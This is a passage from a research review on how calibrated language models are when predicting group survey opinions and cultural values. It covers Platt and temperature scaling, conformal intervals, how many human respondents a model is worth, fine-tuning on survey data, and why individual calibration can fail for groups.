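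Prompt wording can also change the results when researchers study a model's own values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, had 12 models answer ten survey questions on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust, then placed them on a well-known map of cultural values alongside 88 countries. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B, the most affected model, by up to 2.41 units, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11 units.

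Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the variation in each model's answers, across repeated runs and different wordings, with the differences between models. The variation within a model was larger in 42% of the cases they could measure. This figure probably overstates the noise, because they added the standard deviations from runs and wordings directly. If each were 0.6, their method would give 1.2, while the usual method for independent errors would give about 0.85. The differences between models may also be much smaller than the differences between countries.

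These models were giving their own answers, which is a different task from predicting a country's answers. Predictions about named societies may be less sensitive to wording. When Eriksson and colleagues tried two other versions of their prompt, all four models still underestimated the differences between societies. Confidence could shift with tone even when predictions do not, so a study comparing a model's confidence about two countries should use several wordings for both.

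### Whether models are more overconfident about less documented societies

The evidence suggests, but does not show, that language models are most overconfident about the societies they know least. Models make larger errors about norms in less developed societies, and they are often very confident when they are wrong about cultural facts. The pattern would follow if their confidence in predictions about groups is just as insensitive to what they know. No study described here measured both error and confidence in such predictions country by country.

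The exceptions also make it risky to assume that confidence stays the same in every country and language. HCX SEED-14B declined far more questions in its weaker language, and GPT-4o's strong wording remained informative outside English. The countries where models predict well may also depend on what they are predicting. Li and Ji's models did not generally predict the effects of climate messages well in the same countries where they predicted responses well.

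The choice of languages also weakens the evidence. French, German, Japanese and Mandarin all have enormous written records, and MSQA leaves out Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. A society can also have little written about it even if its main language is English or French. We can therefore infer little about the least documented societies from results by language. Surveys of those societies may also be noisier, which would make models look more overconfident than they are.

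In the norms data, GPT-5's average error was 0.60 points in one society and 1.34 in another. If its errors in each society were normally distributed around zero, a 90% interval would have to extend about 1.2 points either side of the estimate in the first society and about 2.8 in the second. If GPT-5 used the narrower interval for both, its coverage in the second society would be only about 54%. If it used the wider interval for both, it would be badly underconfident in the first.

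## Whether calibration methods correct the overconfidence

If a model is overconfident in a consistent way, a researcher can measure the error on questions with known answers and correct for it on new ones. The simplest methods change only the model's confidence or the width of its intervals. Training a model on human data can also improve the predictions themselves.

### Rescaling stated confidence

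Rescaling replaces a model's stated confidence with how often its past predictions at that confidence were correct. The researcher first has the model predict survey results that are already known and state its confidence that each prediction is within five points. The researcher then fits a curve relating stated confidence to the share of predictions that were that close, and uses it to adjust the model's confidence on new questions.

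One common curve, called Platt scaling, is

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the stated confidence, *q* is the corrected one, and the researcher chooses *a* and *b* to fit the known results. If *a* is -0.5 and *b* is 0.5, a stated 95% becomes 73%, 85% becomes 59% and 60% becomes 43%. If *b* is zero, the stated confidence contained no information, and every prediction gets the same corrected figure.

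Rescaling changes the model's stated confidence but leaves its prediction the same. If the model predicts 62% agreement, it still predicts 62% after rescaling, and only the probability it gives of being within five points of the actual result changes. Rescaling also requires many questions with known results. If a model gets 60% of 25 questions right, the margin of error is about 19 points, which is as large as many of the overconfidence gaps researchers want to correct.

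### The audit of 14 social-science constructs

*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* reports one of the larger tests of rescaling, though it covers measuring text rather than predicting group behaviour. Eight models scored texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness or hate speech, and the researchers compared four ways of estimating a model's confidence that its score was close to the human label.

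| Confidence measure | How it works | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model gives the probability that its score is within the tolerance | 0.34–0.54 |
| Repeated answers | The model scores the text several times, and confidence is the largest share of scores that fit in a window twice the tolerance wide | 0.43–0.65 |
| Probability of the score | The geometric mean of the token probabilities in the written score | 0.18–0.23 |
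| Probability of "True" | The model judges whether its own score is correct | 0.36–0.69 |

Each range runs from the best model to the worst. Token probabilities were available for only four open models, and the researchers tested repeated answers on smaller samples. More accurate scoring did not bring better calibration. GPT-5-mini's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.605, but its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.466.

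Relying on such confidence can be worse than ignoring it. In one test, GPT-5-nano judged whether sentences from the US central bank's minutes favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, and the researchers estimated how strongly the bank's stance was related to inflation. The estimate was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. When they kept only the sentences where the model's confidence was above 90, which should have improved the data, the estimate fell to 0.026.

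The researchers used 1,000 labelled texts for each of nine datasets, and Platt scaling cut average expected calibration error (ECE) from between 0.19 and 0.70 to between 0.01 and 0.04. But many of the corrected confidences clustered near the model's overall accuracy. The researchers argue that this destroys useful information, and they prefer temperature scaling, which usually sets *a* to zero and adjusts only *b*.

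However, their own Brier scores, where lower is better, favour Platt scaling. Scores were 0.13 to 0.22 after Platt scaling and 0.22 to 0.26 after temperature scaling, while a model that gave 50% every time would score 0.25. Temperature scaling can move a confidence towards 50% but not past it, so it can't correct a model that is 80% confident and right 30% of the time. Platt scaling fits a rising curve, which can't change the order of the predictions, so the bunching mostly shows that the original confidence was a poor guide to which predictions were right, not that the method is at fault.

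The researchers also tried distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. If GPT-5-nano gives a text a politeness score of 72 with 70% confidence, for example, the training target puts 70% on the band of scores that contains 72 and divides the other 30% among the remaining nine bands. They trained BERT, a much smaller and older model, on such targets and used its probabilities as the new confidence. Across nine constructs, average ECE fell from 0.403 to 0.228 and the Brier score from 0.376 to 0.248.

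Distillation avoids the need for human labels by taking its training targets from the larger model, but its Brier score of 0.248 is barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Platt scaling, which is fitted to human labels, brought GPT-5-nano's ECE down to 0.023 and its Brier score to 0.161 on the same datasets, so most of the improvement came from using human labels. It is also unclear how much of the original error was overconfidence, since the study reports no signed calibration gaps and describes GPT-5-nano as underconfident about formality.

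### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction builds an interval from a model's past errors, so it works even if the model doesn't state its confidence. Suppose a researcher has 19 survey questions with known results and wants a 90% interval for a new one. The model predicts all 19 results, and the researcher sorts the errors by size and takes the 18th smallest. If that error is 11 points, a new prediction of 62% gets an interval from 51% to 73%.

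This works if the new question comes from the same pool as the other 19. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the old errors is 18 in 20, or 90%. In general, with *n* known questions and a target coverage of 1 - *α*, the researcher uses the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, and it works for any model, however bad. A bad model simply gets wide intervals.

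The 90% is an average over all the sets of 19 questions the researcher might have drawn. For any one set, there is about an 8% chance that the margin will cover fewer than 80% of new questions. Using more known questions reduces this risk. The errors also include survey noise, so the interval is meant to contain the result of another survey of similar size, not the exact share in the population.

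A fixed margin of 11 points may be too wide for easy questions and too narrow for hard ones, even if coverage is right on average. When a model gives its own intervals, the researcher can instead divide each past error by the half-width the model gave. If the 18th smallest ratio is 1.8, the researcher multiplies the half-width for each new question by 1.8, so plus or minus five points becomes plus or minus nine. This corrects widths that are too small overall while keeping any information they contain about which questions are hard.

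### How many real respondents a model is worth

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* similarly uses questions with known human answers to decide how many simulated respondents to count. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect questions like the new one that real people have already answered, and have the model simulate many answers to each.
2. For each question, calculate an interval from the first *k* simulated answers.
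3. For each value of *k*, count how often the interval misses the real respondents' average.
4. Choose the largest *k* for which the miss rate is no more than half the target, and was no higher at any smaller *k*.
5. Simulate *k* answers to the new question and calculate the interval in the same way.

For a yes-or-no question, the interval is

$$\bar{y}_k \pm z\,s_k\sqrt{\frac{C}{k}}$$

where *ȳ*<sub>k</sub> and *s*<sub>k</sub> are the average and standard deviation of the simulated answers, *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and *C* is a number above 1 that makes the interval wider than usual. Without this widening, an interval centred on a biased average may never reach the target coverage, whatever the value of *k*.

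The limit in step 4 is half the target because the intervals are checked against a sample average rather than the true average. If an interval lies entirely above the true average, there is about a 50% chance that the sample average falls below the true average, in which case the interval misses both. The interval therefore misses the sample average at least about half as often as it misses the true average.

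For yes-or-no questions, *k* divided by *C* is roughly the number of real respondents the model is worth. On a single question where the simulated share is 60% and the true share is 50%, the interval reaches the truth only if

$$\frac{k}{C}\le\frac{1.96^2\times0.6\times0.4}{0.10^2}\approx 92$$

If the true share is 40%, the limit falls to 23. Doubling the error cuts the model's value to a quarter, just as surveying a quarter as many people doubles a survey's margin of error.

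The researchers tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from American surveys and 412 school mathematics questions, which the models answered as simulated students. They chose *k* using a random 60% of the questions and tested the intervals on the rest. The intervals missed the true value about as often as intended, or less often. GPT-4o did best on opinions, where its simulated answers were about as informative as those of 58 real people. On mathematics, every model's answers were only as informative as those of about 20 real students or fewer. A real poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly divided question.

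These intervals avoided overconfidence mainly by being very wide. The experiments used a more cautious formula than the one above, which gave GPT-4o 95% intervals for opinions that were at least 0.7 wide on a scale from -1 to 1. The mathematics intervals extended at least half the scale on either side of the estimate, so they often ruled out very little. No choice of *k* can make an inaccurate simulation informative, but the models tested were mostly old, and simulations by better ones might be as informative as larger samples of people.

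### Training on human data

Fine-tuning on human data changes the predictions as well as the confidence. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on World Values Survey results, using 150 questions and 46 countries. For each question, they adjusted the model to bring its token probabilities for the answer options closer to the real split in the named country. This improved the predicted splits for every model.

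Cao and colleagues call the task a form of calibration, because the model's probabilities should match how often people choose each answer. But this training gives a model no information about how large its errors are, so the study leaves open whether the trained models could judge their own accuracy any better.

The same distinction applies to Chiron, the model in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained it on questionnaires, personal writing and social-science experiments. Published experiments usually report averages and standard deviations but not each participant's answers, so the researchers took answers generated by other language models and edited them until their statistics matched the published ones. This gave them 23,191 virtual participants across 63 experiments. They then trained Chiron to produce these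 varied answers from a single description of the experiment.

Chiron's average error on 25 effects from experiments left out of the training was 0.224. This is 82.2% to 94.3% lower than the errors of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 72% lower than that of the Qwen model from which the researchers built Chiron. The effects are measured in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

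Part of this large improvement comes from the choice of units. If a message raises people's average rating by 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, *d* is 0.5. A simulation that gets the 0.5 exactly right but has a standard deviation of only 0.2 gives a *d* of 2.5. The three larger models' answers varied too little, and in one comparison each of them gave answers that didn't vary at all. On a measure of how well the answers matched people's, Chiron's error was only 40% to 54% lower than the other models'. Chiron also predicted the direction of effects somewhat better, with 90.5% right compared with 79% to 83%.

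Chiron predicted fewer false effects than the other models but missed more real ones. Across 53 statistical tests, it correctly reproduced 14 results in which people had shown no significant effect, while the other models reproduced two to five. But it reproduced only 20 of the significant effects, compared with 29 to 31 for the others. Overall, Chiron matched the human result in 34 tests and none of the other models matched more than 36, so it was not clearly more accurate.

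These results mostly show that Chiron reduces compression. Ye and colleagues did not test whether it could give a realistic margin of error for its predictions. The Luxembourgish study of readers' likes and dislikes remains the clearest case in which fine-tuning improved both accuracy and calibration, but it tested predictions about individuals.

### New countries, topics and periods

All these corrections assume that a model's errors on new questions will resemble its errors on old ones. Suppose a researcher sets 90% intervals using countries where the errors are normally distributed around zero, then uses the same margin in a country where they are typically twice as large. The intervals would contain the true value only about 59% of the time. The opinion test in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* could not reveal such a failure, because the researchers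 randomly split one pool of questions into calibration and test sets.

Cao and colleagues tested new countries and new questions separately. The table gives the results for the base version of Llama 3 8B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| African countries not in the training data, familiar questions | 0.768 | 0.858 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.749 | 0.770 |
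| African countries not in the training data, new questions | 0.759 | 0.773 |

Training helped much more with new countries than with new questions. All seven trained models scored higher on the new-country test than on the new-question test, though the difference was small for some. Much of the improvement on the new-country test probably came from learning how people in general answer its questions, since the trained model still scored 0.823 when the prompt named a random country.

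Chiron's advantage also shrank outside the areas it had trained on. It correctly predicted 52.2% of individuals' answers in the 25 training areas, compared with 42.5% for the best other model. In four areas left out of that training, the figures were 39.1% and 37.0%.

There is less evidence on whether corrections still work in later periods. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, simulated how people in the United Arab Emirates changed their movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. They rescaled the predicted behaviour, not the model's confidence, to fit data up to March 2021, then tested the rescaled predictions on data from October 2021 onwards. The average error was 21% lower than that of a standard statistical method, but the error was higher in three of the six categories, including trips to grocery shops. The test used ten simulated people and ten dates,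 which is too few to show how well such corrections last.

A model's errors on results it has memorised will be unusually small, so intervals based on those errors will be too narrow for new questions. To check whether a correction carries over to new settings, researchers can fit it with a whole country, topic or year left out, then test whether coverage holds on the omitted data.

### Why calibrated predictions for individuals can fail for groups

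A model can be perfectly calibrated about individuals even when it is badly wrong about every group. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 people a 60% chance of agreeing with each of two statements. If 80% agree with the first and 40% with the second, both predicted shares are 20 points off. The individual probabilities are still perfectly calibrated, because people agree in 60% of the 2,000 cases.

The reason is that the errors for different people on the same question tend to go in the same direction. If everyone has a probability *p* of agreeing and any two people's answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the share who agree is

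$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\rho\right]$$

where *N* is the number of people. With *p* at 0.6, *N* at 1,000 and no correlation, the share typically differs from 60% by about 1.5 points. With a correlation of one sixth, as in the example, it typically differs by 20. Individual calibration is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how often people agree and not on whether their answers move together.

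Groups whose members influence one another add another difficulty. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, studied 9,455 recorded simulations in which 32 language-model agents repeatedly updated their opinions on a statement. He fitted simple statistical models to predict each agent's next opinion. He then ran these models from the starting opinions alone, so that any early mistake would affect later predictions, and compared the resulting average opinion with the recorded one.

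Better individual predictions did not always improve the group forecast. On new questions, adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved both, reducing the error in the predicted share of the group that agreed by about 1.6 points. Adding past opinions as well produced a smaller but clear improvement in individual predictions, with no detectable difference in the group forecast. The estimated change in the forecast was close to zero, with a 95% interval extending about a quarter to a third of a point either way.

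In one case, adding neighbours' opinions improved predictions for individual Llama agents but raised the error in the group's share from 21 to 27 points. A model that ignored the other agents was worse at predicting individuals, but its group error was only nine points. Itkin chose this case because it clearly shows the two measures moving in opposite directions, so it is not typical. It is still a useful warning, but the agents were artificial and the study does not show how often this happens with people.

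The most direct safeguard is to calibrate the group totals themselves. A researcher can add up the individual predictions for each of many past questions, compare the totals with the survey results, and use the differences to set conformal intervals.
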